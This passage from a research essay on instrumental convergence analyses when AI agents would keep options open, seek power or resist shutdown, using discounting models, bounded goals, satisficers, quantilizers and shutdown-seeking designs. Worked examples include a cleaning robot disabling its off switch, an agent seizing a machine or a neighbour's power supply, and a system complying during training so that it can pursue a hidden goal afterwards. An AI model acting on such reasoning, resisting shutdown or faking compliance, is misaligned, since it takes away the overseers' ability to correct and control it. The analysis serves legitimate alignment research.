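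Barrington applies this to shutdown. The agent would prefer that nobody press its off button, but it has one duty not to interfere with the button and another to comply if someone presses it. Staying on is still valuable to this agent, but it won't use forbidden means to stay on, much as Thorstad won't rob a bank for money he could use. Barrington expects such a system to look for loopholes, so its designers would have to specify the duties precisely. A purely act-based agent, by contrast, gains nothing from a loophole that keeps it running.

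The rounding gives the agent another reason to think ahead. It could divide one certain killing into a hundred acts that each carry a 1 percent risk, and each risk would round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. But an agent with a long-term goal would then have a reason to save its allowance of risk for when it is worth more, which is a way of keeping an option open.

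### Acting well without having prepared

A single good act often depends on abilities the agent must have kept or acquired earlier. For example, giving a useful answer at five o'clock requires power, a functioning memory and some knowledge of the subject. One could therefore object that an agent with an act-based goal should look after these things in advance.

An agent whose goal is confined to its present act has no reason to gain an ability for later use. Suppose an hour's study from four o'clock would raise the agent's chance of knowing the answer to a question at five from 30 to 90 percent. At four the agent counts only what it does at four, so the study is worth nothing to it. At five it could use the knowledge, but it is too late to study.

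The reply preserves the exception, but such an agent will often be unprepared and truthfully say that it doesn't know. It can't plan by *backward chaining*, which Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes as starting from a desired outcome and working back through the intermediate steps to an action. One commenter on *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that this kind of planning is so useful that most competent programs probably do some form of it. Another comment describes a chess program that plans towards a win but searches only chess moves, and so never considers resisting shutdown. This restricts the plans the program considers, but its goal is still about an outcome, so within the game it still benefits from positions that keep many good moves available.

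Designers can make up for the agent's lack of preparation by building in the abilities it needs, as the makers of a pocket calculator do. They can also make preparation one of the required acts, with a rule such as "study from four to five". The agent then studies because the rule requires it, without valuing what it will know at five. But in both cases the designers have done the planning, so the agent will be ready only for needs they foresaw.

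Whether an agent has a reason to keep its options open also depends on what counts as one act. Saying what it now believes takes a few seconds, but giving the correct answer could take a week of computing, and until the answer is ready the agent has a reason to stay switched on and to find a faster computer.

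## Short horizons and steep discounting

An agent that values only the immediate reward from its present act has no use for later options. Most goals give later rewards some weight, though often less than immediate ones. For an agent with such a goal, keeping options open means giving up some reward now for a possibly larger one later.

Suppose the agent can collect a reward of r on every step from now on. Alternatively, it can spend k steps earning nothing in order to reach a position that pays b on every step after that. With a discount factor of γ, the first plan is worth r/(1 − γ) and the second is worth γ^k × b/(1 − γ). The agent should therefore invest only if

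γ^k > r/b

Let r be 1/2, the average of one random reward between 0 and 1, and let b be 3/4, the average of the best of three. Then r/b is 2/3. A one-step investment is worthwhile if γ is above 0.667, but a ten-step investment requires a γ above 0.960, and a hundred-step investment a γ above 0.996.

Now suppose the agent gives equal weight to the next T steps and none to anything later. Not investing is worth rT and investing is worth b(T − k), so with the same rewards the agent should invest only if T exceeds 3k. When T is exactly 3k, an agent that invests earns nothing for a third of the time and 1.5 times as much per step in the rest, so both plans give the same total.

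These thresholds use average rewards. An agent that knows its own rewards compares its actual r with its actual b. If the immediate reward and the three later ones are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, investing is better for a fraction 3/4 × γ^k of goals.

| Discount factor | 1-step investment | 10-step investment | 100-step investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | under 0.1% | practically 0% |
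| 0.9 | 68% | 26% | 0.002% |
| 0.99 | 74% | 68% | 27% |
| 0.999 | 75% | 74% | 68% |

The share never exceeds 75 percent, however patient the agent is, because for a quarter of goals the immediate reward is the highest of the four. It passes one half at the same thresholds as before.

Investing is the worse choice at low discount factors only because the agent earns less during the k steps. If it could go on earning r during those steps, it should invest whenever b is greater than r, however impatient it is. If it could earn 0.4 per step during a ten-step investment, the threshold would fall from 0.960 to about 0.882. Steep discounting therefore gives an agent a reason to pass up an option only when taking it lowers its near-term reward.

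### Why the theorem holds at every discount factor

The first group of results in Turner and colleagues covers every discount factor from 0 to 1, but requires the larger branch to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, with the same timing. A branch that offers the same rooms ten steps later doesn't contain such a copy, so the results don't apply to it and don't conflict with the table.

The results that disregard delays and those in the blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* apply only at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only for γ close to 1.

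Taken literally, γ = 0 removes every reward except that of the current state, which the agent cannot change. Every policy is then optimal, as Turner notes in his thesis. To get a more useful answer, Turner and colleagues define the case as the limit as γ approaches 0. In this limit, the agent moves to whichever next state has the highest reward, and later rewards matter only if there is a tie.

On the eight-state map, the agent can reach Off, Left hall or Right hall in one step from Start. If all the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of these three states has a one-in-three chance of having the highest reward. For an agent that considers only the next reward, left and right are equally likely to be optimal, even though the right side offers the extra option of staying in Right B. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, right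 is more likely to be optimal than left.

Equal chances are compatible with the theorem because its weak form allows ties. Reassigning rewards among states doesn't change a distribution that treats every state alike, so for such a distribution the theorem implies only that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left. The strict form, which rules out an equally strong claim for going left, covers only discount factors strictly between 0 and 1.

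Thorstad extends the strict form to γ = 0 when he restates the theorems. This is a mistake for POWER, which at γ = 0 depends only on the states one step away. Left hall and Right hall each lead to two rooms, so swapping the left and right rewards works equally well in both directions, and neither hall has an advantage.

The result for optimal actions is less clear-cut, because it depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose exactly two of the eight states give a reward of 1. If the agent counted only the next state's reward, each exit would be the only best choice in five of the 28 possible arrangements, and the other 13 would be ties. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, later rewards break ten of those ties. The counts are then the same as at γ = 0.9, where the right exit is best slightly more often than the left. So even an extremely impatient agent may favour the side with more options,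 but only to break a tie.

At low positive discount factors, the right side has only a tiny advantage. If Left B and Right B each give a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any, going right is worth about 3.8 more than going left at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.1, it is worth only about 0.001 more, and an extra reward of 0.02 in Left hall would outweigh that.

### Options nearby and options far away

POWER depends on the discount factor γ, so an agent may seek it in different places as γ changes. Consider two states, A and B. State A leads to three booths, which all lead to the same final room. State B leads to one corridor, which leads to five final rooms. The agent can't leave a final room. With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of A is 3/4 − γ/4 and the POWER of B is 1/2 + γ/3. A has more POWER when γ is below 3/7, because it offers more choice on the next step, and B has more when γ is above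 3/7.

Turner proves general versions of both extremes. At γ = 0, if moves are deterministic and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the move that gains the most POWER leads to the state with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay put, no move gains more POWER than staying, because the agent can still go anywhere later. He suggests that greedier policies may tend to accumulate short-term POWER, and patient ones long-term POWER.

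Computer experiments by Edouard Harris, which measured POWER across the squares of a maze, are consistent with this. When the agent had a short horizon, POWER was highest at local junctions, where the agent could immediately choose among several directions.

But seeking POWER, even over the short term, isn't always best for an impatient agent. Turner's thesis includes a map on which one branch has more POWER than the other at every positive discount factor. When γ = 0.12 and rewards are drawn from a distribution that makes high rewards more common than low ones, the branch with less POWER has about a 0.91 probability of being optimal.

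### Four things people call a short horizon

The discount factor is part of the agent's goal, and it reduces the weight of distant losses as well as distant gains. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and will shut down in ten steps unless it gives up its present reward to prevent this. At γ = 0.9, the agent gives up 1 to preserve about 3.5 in discounted future reward. At γ = 0.5, it would preserve only 0.002, so it should let the shutdown happen. If it could wait and prevent the shutdown at the last moment, it might still do so. The relative weights it gives to any two dates stay the same as time passes. Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens, so an agent that discounts this way can reverse its preference between two dates as they approach.

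A risk of shutdown can look like discounting. An agent with no time preference but a 10 percent chance of shutting down after each step will choose among investments as if γ were 0.9, as long as it can't change the risk. If it can reduce the risk to 1 percent, it has a strong reason to do so, because its expected number of working steps would rise from 10 to 100. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no such risk lacks this reason, even though the two would otherwise behave identically.

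A deadline is also part of the goal, but all the time before it can count fully, and an investment is worth less as the deadline approaches. With 40 steps left, the ten-step investment described above yields 22.5 instead of 20, so an agent should make it. With 30 steps left, the agent would gain nothing by investing.

Survival matters until the deadline. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, argues that if a goal requires a period of continued operation, shutdown before the end of that period must leave the goal less fully achieved. This doesn't depend on how common such goals are. Whether the agent should try to prevent shutdown depends on what it would have to give up to do so. Suppose a cleaning robot has a 30-minute shift, during which every minute of cleaning counts equally, and can spend the first three minutes disabling its off switch. It gains by doing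 so if there is more than a 10 percent chance that someone will otherwise switch it off at the start. A precaution that took the whole shift would never be worthwhile, because it would leave no time for cleaning.

The horizon of the goal a system acquires need not match the length of its training episodes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that knows it is in training and has a goal other than the one its trainers reward. If the system plans myopically, it acts on its own goal immediately, and training then modifies it. If it plans over a long horizon, it does what the trainers reward until training ends so that it can pursue its own goal afterwards.

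By behaving well during training, the second system therefore gives up value now to get more later. Suppose acting on its own goal would yield a value of 1 per step for ten steps, after which training would remove the goal and the system would get nothing more by that goal's standards. Alternatively, it could comply for a hundred steps, get nothing, and then get 1 on every step. The second plan is better if γ^100 + γ^10 is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.982. Here γ is the discount factor of the system's own goal, even if every training episode lasts only one step. The horizon that real training instils and the patience that language models show in tests are empirical questions.

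An agent may care about the whole future but be able to work out only the next few steps. This limit can make open options more valuable to the agent, because it leaves the agent more uncertain. For instance, a chess program that can search only a few moves ahead may rate the positions it reaches partly by how many moves they leave available.

Suppose a patient but short-sighted agent can see one path to a permanent reward of 0.6 per step and another to a junction with five rooms, which it can inspect when it gets there. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best one averages about 0.83, so the agent should head for the junction. An agent that could see the whole map might know that all five rooms give less than 0.6, in which case the junction would be worthless to it. The short-sighted agent may also miss valuable options beyond its view, but it has good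 reason to keep the ones it knows about.

### Fast surroundings and large stakes

Even with a low daily discount factor, preparation can still be worthwhile if it takes only minutes. At 0.9 per day, ten days of preparation is worthwhile only if b is at least 2.9 times r. If the same preparation takes ten minutes, b needs to exceed r by only about 0.07 percent. A program that can copy its data or rent another computer in a few seconds could have a good reason to do so, even if outcomes a month away hardly count toward its goal.

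Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can reach every state in one step and can remain in any of them, its POWER is as high as possible whatever the discount factor. With 99 such states and independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 0.99. An impatient agent can therefore have high POWER if its options are close enough.

Distance also matters more to an agent that discounts steeply. Turner and colleagues show that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.9 at γ = 0.1. A patient agent loses little by moving away from a junction, because it can come back.

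A large enough reward can also make up for a delay, but the reward required grows exponentially with the length of the delay. At γ = 0.9, b must be about 2.9 times r for a ten-step investment, about 37,600 times r for a hundred steps, and about 6 × 10^45 times r for a thousand. An agent rewarded for each paperclip, without limit, might achieve the hundred-step ratio if it could take over a large part of the world's industry. But if the reward can't exceed 1 per step in any state and the agent already gets 1/2, no investment that takes seven steps or more is worthwhile at this discount factor.

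Growth can keep pace with discounting. Suppose the agent's resources grow by 12 percent per step as long as it spends nothing, and its reward is proportional to the resources it eventually spends. At γ = 0.9, each further step of waiting multiplies the discounted reward by 1.12 × 0.9, or about 1.01. The agent should therefore keep accumulating resources until the growth slows. If growth were less than about 11 percent per step, the agent should instead spend everything at once.

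Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict how artificial agents behave if they have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Power on that scale strengthens the case for preparation, but an impatient agent must also be able to gain it soon. The ratios above assume that success is certain. If the agent had a one-in-ten chance of success and would earn nothing if it failed, each ratio would have to be ten times as high.

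### Quick grabs by impatient agents

Impatience can give an agent a reason to seize resources that a patient agent would acquire more slowly. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step working by hand and could earn 1 per step with a machine. Building a machine takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing. Taking someone else's machine takes only one step, during which it also earns nothing. The agent can then use the stolen machine for 20 steps, after which an automatic security system recovers it and locks the agent up for good.

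| Discount factor | Work by hand | Take a machine | Build a machine | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.0002 | Work by hand |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 3.5 | Take |
| 0.98 | 25.0 | 16.3 | 40.9 | Build |

Taking the machine is the best plan at any discount factor between about 0.5 and 0.95. The agent quickly gains a useful resource but gives up all its later options, which is consistent with the claim that short horizons weaken the reason to keep options open. The example also shows that this reason can conflict with the reason to acquire resources, although the two usually support each other. An impatient agent may want the machine because it gives so little weight to the long confinement that follows.

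When the discount factor is below about 0.5, the agent leaves the machine alone only because taking it means giving up one step's reward. If the agent could take the machine and use it in the same step, it would immediately receive a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, so even the most impatient agent should take it.

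## Bounded goals that can be finished

An agent can also have no use for later options because it already has everything it wants. If its only goal is to have ten paperclips, a bigger factory is no use to it once it has them. The table gives three ways to bound a goal. In it, c is the amount subtracted for each unit of work, on a scale where success is worth 1.

| Bound on | Example | How the goal scores a result |
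|---|---|---|
| Amount | "Make ten paperclips" | 1 if there are at least ten, otherwise 0 |
| Effort | "Make ten paperclips with little work" | The same, minus c for each unit of work |
| Scope | "Keep this room at 20 degrees" | By the state of this room alone |

A designer can also leave the goal unbounded and change how the agent picks a plan, so that it doesn't look for the best one.

### A quart of milk

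Gallow's agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources usually just delays the delivery. But some preparation can help. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes on foot. A bicycle takes two minutes to fetch and cuts the trip to 12, so the agent should fetch it. Preparation that takes 30 minutes or more is never worthwhile, because the agent could have delivered the milk by then. A faster vehicle would be useful if one were already outside, but that doesn't make it rational to build one.

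Gallow uses the milk example only to show that instrumental convergence has exceptions, which the thesis allows. He also proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each over the other.

The agent in this example may also keep acting after it has left the milk at a door. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it was the wrong door. If it was, the milk still hasn't been delivered, and the agent still wants it delivered as soon as possible. The agent therefore has a reason to go back and check, and its goal doesn't specify when to stop checking.

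### Ten paperclips, counted again and again

Bostrom raised this problem for goals of producing a limited amount of something in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, an agent that only wants to make ten paperclips will always gain more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping.

Suppose the agent appears to have made its ten paperclips, with a 0.99 chance that it has succeeded. Each extra check halves the remaining chance of failure.

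| Checks | Chance of success | Gain from the latest check | Value if each check costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | 0.995375 |

An agent whose only goal is to maximise the chance of success never stops checking. The eleventh check raises that chance by only about five in a million, but that is still an increase. If the agent runs out of ways to check with its present equipment, it has a reason to get more equipment.

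These figures assume that the agent can replace a faulty paperclip when it finds one. Checking alone doesn't make success more likely, because it only tells the agent whether it has already succeeded. So the objection applies only while the agent can still make or repair paperclips, which gives it a reason to keep its tools and wire after it has apparently finished.

Checking can also do damage. If each check carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruining the result beyond repair, the agent should stop after six checks, because a seventh would reduce the chance of failure by less than the risk it adds. A deadline would also end the checking. But an agent with no deadline and a harmless way to check has no reason to stop, even if it wants only ten paperclips.

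### A price on work

If the goal subtracts 0.001 for each check, the agent stops after three, because the fourth would add only 0.000625. Reducing the penalty a thousandfold, to 0.000001, raises the number of checks only to 13.

The penalty for work also limits what the agent would do by other means. After three checks, its plan is worth 0.99575. Certain success with no work would be worth 1, so no additional option, however powerful, can be worth more than 0.00425 to the agent.

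This ceiling exists only because the amount is also limited. If every paperclip added 1 to the score and took one unit of work to make, a penalty of 0.001 per unit of work would hardly matter, and the agent would keep making paperclips for as long as it could.

A penalty on work may not put an end to the checking if it covers only the agent's own work. Suppose the agent can build a second machine for a penalty of 0.002, and the goal doesn't penalize anything that machine does afterwards. The machine checks and repairs the paperclips forever, which brings the chance of success arbitrarily close to 1. Building it is therefore worth about 0.998, which is better than doing three checks by hand.

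A more careful designer would penalize the second machine's work too. That requires tracing which later events the agent caused, which is much harder than counting the agent's own movements.

### A goal about one room

A bound on scope limits what the agent cares about, but not where it gets its resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize this with a model in which an agent acts in separate regions. They call the agent *indifferent* to a region if the region's state never affects its score. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that may tie up resources for a time but uses none up permanently and produces new ones. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later return it.

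An agent may have a plan that gains no resources from a region it is indifferent to. If the region offers a "cheap lunch", a way to gain more resources than it uses, and the plan leaves enough resources unused to carry it out, the agent can add it without lowering its score, so indifference to the region gives the agent no reason to leave it alone.

On its own, this only makes the two plans equally good. The agent will prefer the extra resources only if it has a use for them. Suppose a robot's goal is to keep one room at 20 degrees tonight, and there is a 5 percent chance that its battery will run out. A cable to the neighbour's supply would reduce this to 1 percent, raising the robot's chance of success by 4 percentage points. The neighbour's room would go cold, but that room isn't part of the robot's goal.

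A penalty of 0.05 for laying the cable would stop the robot from laying it. So would a goal that gave enough weight to the neighbour's room, or a penalty on gaining power, which would make self-limitation part of the agent's goal. If the battery were certain to last, the cable would be worthless even without these measures. Restricting the goal to "this room only" doesn't stop the robot, and may make matters worse, because it leaves the neighbour's comfort out of the robot's calculations.

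### Accepting what is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough and does not look for the best one. A satisficer that requires a 0.95 chance of success can stop as soon as it appears to have made its ten paperclips, because its chance of success is already 0.99. If it required 0.999, it would need four checks. An extra option can help a satisficer meet its standard only if none of its existing plans is good enough.

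A satisficer differs from a maximiser with a capped goal. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), a blog post on AI safety, defines a satisficer by the expected result it will accept. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips meets its target once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. A maximiser with its goal capped at nine counts no paperclips beyond the ninth, but it still tries to make the expected count as high as possible.

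A satisficer can be more reckless than a capped maximiser, as a gamble described in the comments on Armstrong's post shows. Suppose a plan has a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected output is ten paperclips, so the satisficer accepts it. The capped maximiser values the plan at only 9 × 10^−100 and would much rather make nine paperclips.

The definition also doesn't determine which acceptable plan a satisficer will pick. Stopping now and stopping after a thousand checks both meet a threshold of 0.95. A satisficer might make modest demands to avoid arousing opposition, as one commenter suggests, but its threshold doesn't require it to.

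Armstrong also discusses a stricter rule, under which the agent must never let its expected result fall below the threshold in future. An agent with this rule would blind itself or switch itself off once it had reached the threshold, so that it could not receive bad news. If its confidence is 0.99, one thorough inspection has a 1 percent chance of revealing a failure and lowering that confidence far below 0.95. The agent would give something up to avoid the inspection. Being able to learn more is harmful for this unusual agent, even though learning more would not make the paperclips any worse.

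### From satisficer to maximiser

Armstrong argues that a satisficer has no reason not to turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose it has a plan that meets its threshold. A maximiser with the same measure of success could carry out that plan or a better one, so its expected result is at least as high, and becoming a maximiser also meets the threshold. If the original plan is complicated and self-rewriting is simple, the rewrite may be the easier way to succeed. Armstrong concludes that, unless the designers rule out every way of doing this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

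The title of his post overstates this argument's conclusion, which is only that the satisficer's rule permits the rewrite. If stopping now is also acceptable, the satisficer has no reason to prefer the rewrite.

A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that she would take the nine, because they meet her target, so her expected result is 8.5, which is below it. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expected result to 9 and meets the target. Sally should therefore rewrite herself as a maximiser before the toss.

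The example depends on Sally choosing one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the nine paperclips, without needing to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepts this but replies that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. He adds that a satisficer unable to work out every strategy in advance might rewrite itself as a precaution.

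A capped goal avoids the problem in another way. If Sally gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, both strategies are worth 8.5 to her and the rewrite is pointless. But she is then a maximiser with a bounded goal, and may go on checking forever.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called a *quantilizer* to avoid Armstrong's problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a way to formalise satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction of the distribution, such as the best 10 percent.

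A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of actions is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as the base distribution is. If one human in a million would respond to a doubtful paperclip count by taking over a power station to run more checks, the quantilizer would do so with a probability of at most one in 100,000. For the same reason, its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, however harm is measured. If it picked from the top 1 percent, the limit would be a hundred times.

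Maximising is a good way to satisfice, but not necessarily to quantilize. As MIRI explains, a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution, even if the maximiser would get better results. An option is worthless to a quantilizer if the base distribution gives it zero probability, because the quantilizer will never use it. But if the distribution is based on people who tend to keep spare keys and savings, the quantilizer may well do the same.

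Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the tenfold limit applies to each step separately. If an agent quantilizes ten successive steps this way, a plan that needs all ten can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the limit gives no protection against a bizarre plan made up of fairly ordinary steps.

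### Rules that can be redirected

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the power-seeking theorems also apply to many agents that don't maximise. It treats a decision rule as a function that takes a parameter, such as a list of rewards, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome.

A rule is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some fixed rearrangement of the parameter turns every case in which the rule favours A into one in which it favours B. Then, among all rearrangements of any given parameter, at least as many lead the rule to favour B as lead it to favour A. If n rearrangements have this effect and never produce the same parameter twice, at least n times as many lead it to favour B.

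One example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three outcomes. The player dies at once, or survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can go to these outcomes in six ways. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Rule | Favours survival | Tie | Favours death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that satisficing also strictly favours survival in two thirds of the reassignments, but by their own figures it does so in one third, with ties in the rest. Their theorem still holds because it doesn't count ties.

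Averaged over the six reassignments, both agents survive with probability 2/3, as would an agent that ignored the rewards and picked an outcome at random. The satisficer tends to survive because two of the three outcomes require it. It doesn't need a desire to survive or to keep its options open.

The result for satisficers requires that the larger set contain copies of the smaller one, and that exchanging the copies leave the full set of choices unchanged. It also assumes that the satisficer chooses uniformly among everything above its threshold. The matching result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, so it doesn't cover base distributions drawn from human behaviour, which are the kind meant to make quantilizers safe.

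The theorem also requires the rearranged parameters to be among those under consideration. Suppose one outcome is "ten paperclips and no further work" and another is "ten paperclips after a thousand checks". Swapping their rewards can turn a goal that penalizes work into one that rewards it. If we consider only goals that penalize work, the swap isn't allowed, so we can't use it with the theorem to show a tendency towards more checking.

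Even where the conditions hold, Turner and Tadepalli compare only the numbers of parameter settings, as the earlier theorems do. Their result does not show what an agent with a particular bounded goal will do.

### Which bound ends the pursuit

A penalty on effort is the main thing that makes a goal finishable, as long as the goal also limits the amount to be achieved. That limit caps how much success can be worth, and the penalty makes the agent stop when the remaining gain is too small to justify more effort. Limiting the goal's scope does not cap the value of success or make the agent stop.

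A satisficing rule is a poor substitute for a penalty on each check. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 has the same goal as the maximiser that stops after three checks, including the penalty of 0.001 per check. Every plan with from 0 to 49 checks meets its threshold. If it picks among these plans at random, as Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer does, it will make 24.5 checks on average, about eight times as many as the maximiser. It would stop without checking only if it considered that plan first and took the first acceptable plan it found. Its restraint would then come from its search order, which the threshold doesn't determine. A quantilizer can do better, but only if its base distribution makes excessive checking rare.

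Even with a penalty on work, options are valuable at the start. Before the agent has made any paperclips, it would lose almost the whole value of success by being switched off. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit of work, it would do nearly a thousand units to prevent a certain shutdown if no other way took less work. After its third check, it would do at most one unit, because only 0.00125 of the value of success is still at risk.

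## Goals met only by an irreversible step

An agent may permanently close off its options because that is the best means to another goal, or because it wants them closed permanently. A settler who burns his boat for firewood on a cold night would be glad to have a second boat. But if his goal is to settle irreversibly, a second boat defeats it, because he could still leave. Other goals of this kind include taking a vow or making a gift that cannot be revoked, and being switched off permanently.

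Suppose a landowner wants to give a field to her neighbour. She values an irrevocable gift at 10 and a gift she could take back at 6. A clause in the deed that lets her reclaim the field therefore makes the gift worth 4 less to her, even if she is certain she will never use it. The argument that an extra option can't lower the maximum doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the old plans remain available. Her plan was to give the field away with no means of recovering it, and the clause makes that impossible. If she only wanted the neighbour to farm the field, she might value both gifts at 10, and the clause would be worthless but harmless.

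Suppose a donor wants to make a gift she can't take back, but a clause would let her revoke it. If a notary will remove the clause for a fee of 1, she should pay, and the clause then costs her only that fee. The notary and the money are useful to her until she makes the gift. Only an option to take the gift back afterward destroys part of what she wants.

### A firm intention or a locked door

One could object that a firm intention never to use the exit would work as well as removing it. This is correct when removing the exit is only a means to something else, as it was for Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. He would not have needed the ropes if he could have relied on himself to stand still. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which takes its title from this story, is a study of people who restrict their own future choices because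 they expect to benefit.

Many of the commitments that people value for their own sake plausibly don't require an irreversible step. In "What Good Is Commitment?" (2009), the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun treats a commitment as more than a plan, because the person also undertakes to resist later reasons for revising it. She doubts that everyone needs commitments to live well. Ruth Chang, in "Commitments, Reasons, and the Will" (2013), argues that people can give themselves new reasons by an act of will, for instance when they commit themselves to a partner. Neither account requires a commitment to be irreversible. A couple can be fully committed in a country that allows divorce, and if they value choosing each other every day, the freedom to leave is part of what they value.

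But a firm intention not to reclaim the field wouldn't meet the landowner's goal. She wants her neighbour to own it outright, and he would still be farming it only with her permission. Permanent shutdown is an even clearer case. An agent that is off has no intentions, so resolving to stay off can't keep it off. Whether it stays off depends on its hardware and on what other people do.

### Worlds in which every path ends

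By Corollary 6.14 of Turner and colleagues, for most goals the agent avoids any given end state if it has enough others to choose from. This doesn't imply that goals met only by an irreversible step are rare, or that most agents keep their options open forever. For example, an agent might walk down a corridor with ten doors in a row, each leading to a room that it can't leave. It passes one door per step, can't turn back, and has to enter the tenth room if it has passed the other nine. The corridor gives no reward, and the rooms' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

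If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, each room is best for a different tenth of goals. An optimal agent therefore avoids any given room under nine goals in ten, but it always ends up shut in one of them. At a discount factor of 1, its POWER falls from 10/11 (about 0.91) at the first door to 1/2 in the room it chooses. An optimal agent accepts this loss whatever its goal is.

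An agent that knows its rewards walks past the first door because it is going to a particular room, not because it prefers delay. At γ = 1 the walk doesn't reduce the value of the reward, and the first room is the best choice for 10 percent of goals. That share rises to about 36 percent at γ = 0.9 and about 49 percent at γ = 0.8. The corollary therefore supports having a wide choice of end states and taking as long as necessary to reach the best one, but it doesn't support staying in the corridor.

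The corollary also treats a locked room as just another place to put a reward. Swapping the rewards of a locked room and an open one can turn a goal about permanence into a goal about something else. The count therefore doesn't distinguish goals that reward a room for being locked from other goals.

### Are options useful until the step?

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that an agent needs its options until it takes the irreversible step. The landowner has to stay alive and keep her money until she reaches the notary. This reply works for most such goals, but the value of the options depends on how the step can fail.

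Consider an agent whose only goal is to be off permanently, with success worth 1 however long it takes.

| The agent's situation | Extra option | Chance of success without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its switch always works | A second switch | 1 | 1 |
| Each press works with probability 0.9, and it can keep trying | A second switch | 1 | 1 |
| Its switch works with probability 0.9 and allows only one press | A second, independent switch | 0.9 | 0.99 |
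| Its switch always works, but there is a 5 percent chance that someone will restart it | A way to erase all stored copies | 0.95 | 1 |

The reply holds in the last two rows but fails in the first, where the step is certain and available at once. Gallow gives the same kind of example. Self-preservation would be irrational for an agent called Sia whose only goal is to kill herself and who can do so straight away.

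Survival has no value to an agent like Sia, even on the way to her switch, because being destroyed before she reaches it would achieve her goal early. A landowner, by contrast, has to live long enough to reach the notary, or she fails to make her gift.

However, a certain and available step doesn't guarantee that the agent will take it now. If the agent doesn't care when it shuts down, and the switch will always be there, it loses nothing by doing other things first. The goal has to favour an early shutdown. Suppose that being off from now on is worth 1, discounted by γ per step. If the switch works with probability p and allows only one press, spending k steps to make it certain is worthwhile only if

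γ^k > p

At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent with a switch that works 99.9 percent of the time should press it immediately, because even one step of delay loses more value than preparation could add. An agent with γ = 1 should prepare for as long as it takes to remove any chance of failure. If the switch is certain to work (p = 1), preparing reduces the expected value at every γ below 1.

### An AI whose goal is to be off

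Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is shutdown. To get useful work from such a system, its designers put obstacles between it and its off switch, and remove them once it has done what they ask. For example, they might lock the switch in a safe that opens only to someone who can break a cryptographic code. A system that can't break the code has to work for access, but if it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off.

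The switch therefore acts as a trip wire. The designers don't have to detect a dangerous ability, because the system uses that ability to shut itself down. For example, they could guard against a system gaining internet access by putting the shutdown instructions on a website.

Goldstein and Robinson claim two further benefits. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold. The system is also less likely to go on securing its goal forever, as the agent that wants ten paperclips does when it keeps checking them. It can't check anything once it is off, and while it is running it can't mistakenly believe that it has already shut down, since anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. This argument rules out endless checking after shutdown but, as Goldstein and Robinson accept, not preparation before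 it. The system also can't be certain in advance that nobody will restart it.

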